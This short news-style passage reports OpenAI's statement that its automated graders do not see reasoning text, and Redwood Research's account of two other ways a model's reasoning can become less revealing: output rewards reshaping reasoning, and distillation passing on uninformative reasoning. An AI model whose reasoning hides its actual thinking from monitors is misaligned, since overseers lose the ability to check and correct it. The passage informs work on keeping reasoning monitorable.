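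In September, OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the reasoning text, which removes the direct incentive to make that text look good. Redwood Research had described two other ways reasoning can become less revealing. Rewards for a model's outputs can change how it reasons, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs can inherit uninformative reasoning. Redwood Research considered it very plausible that either had a larger effect than the accidental grading.
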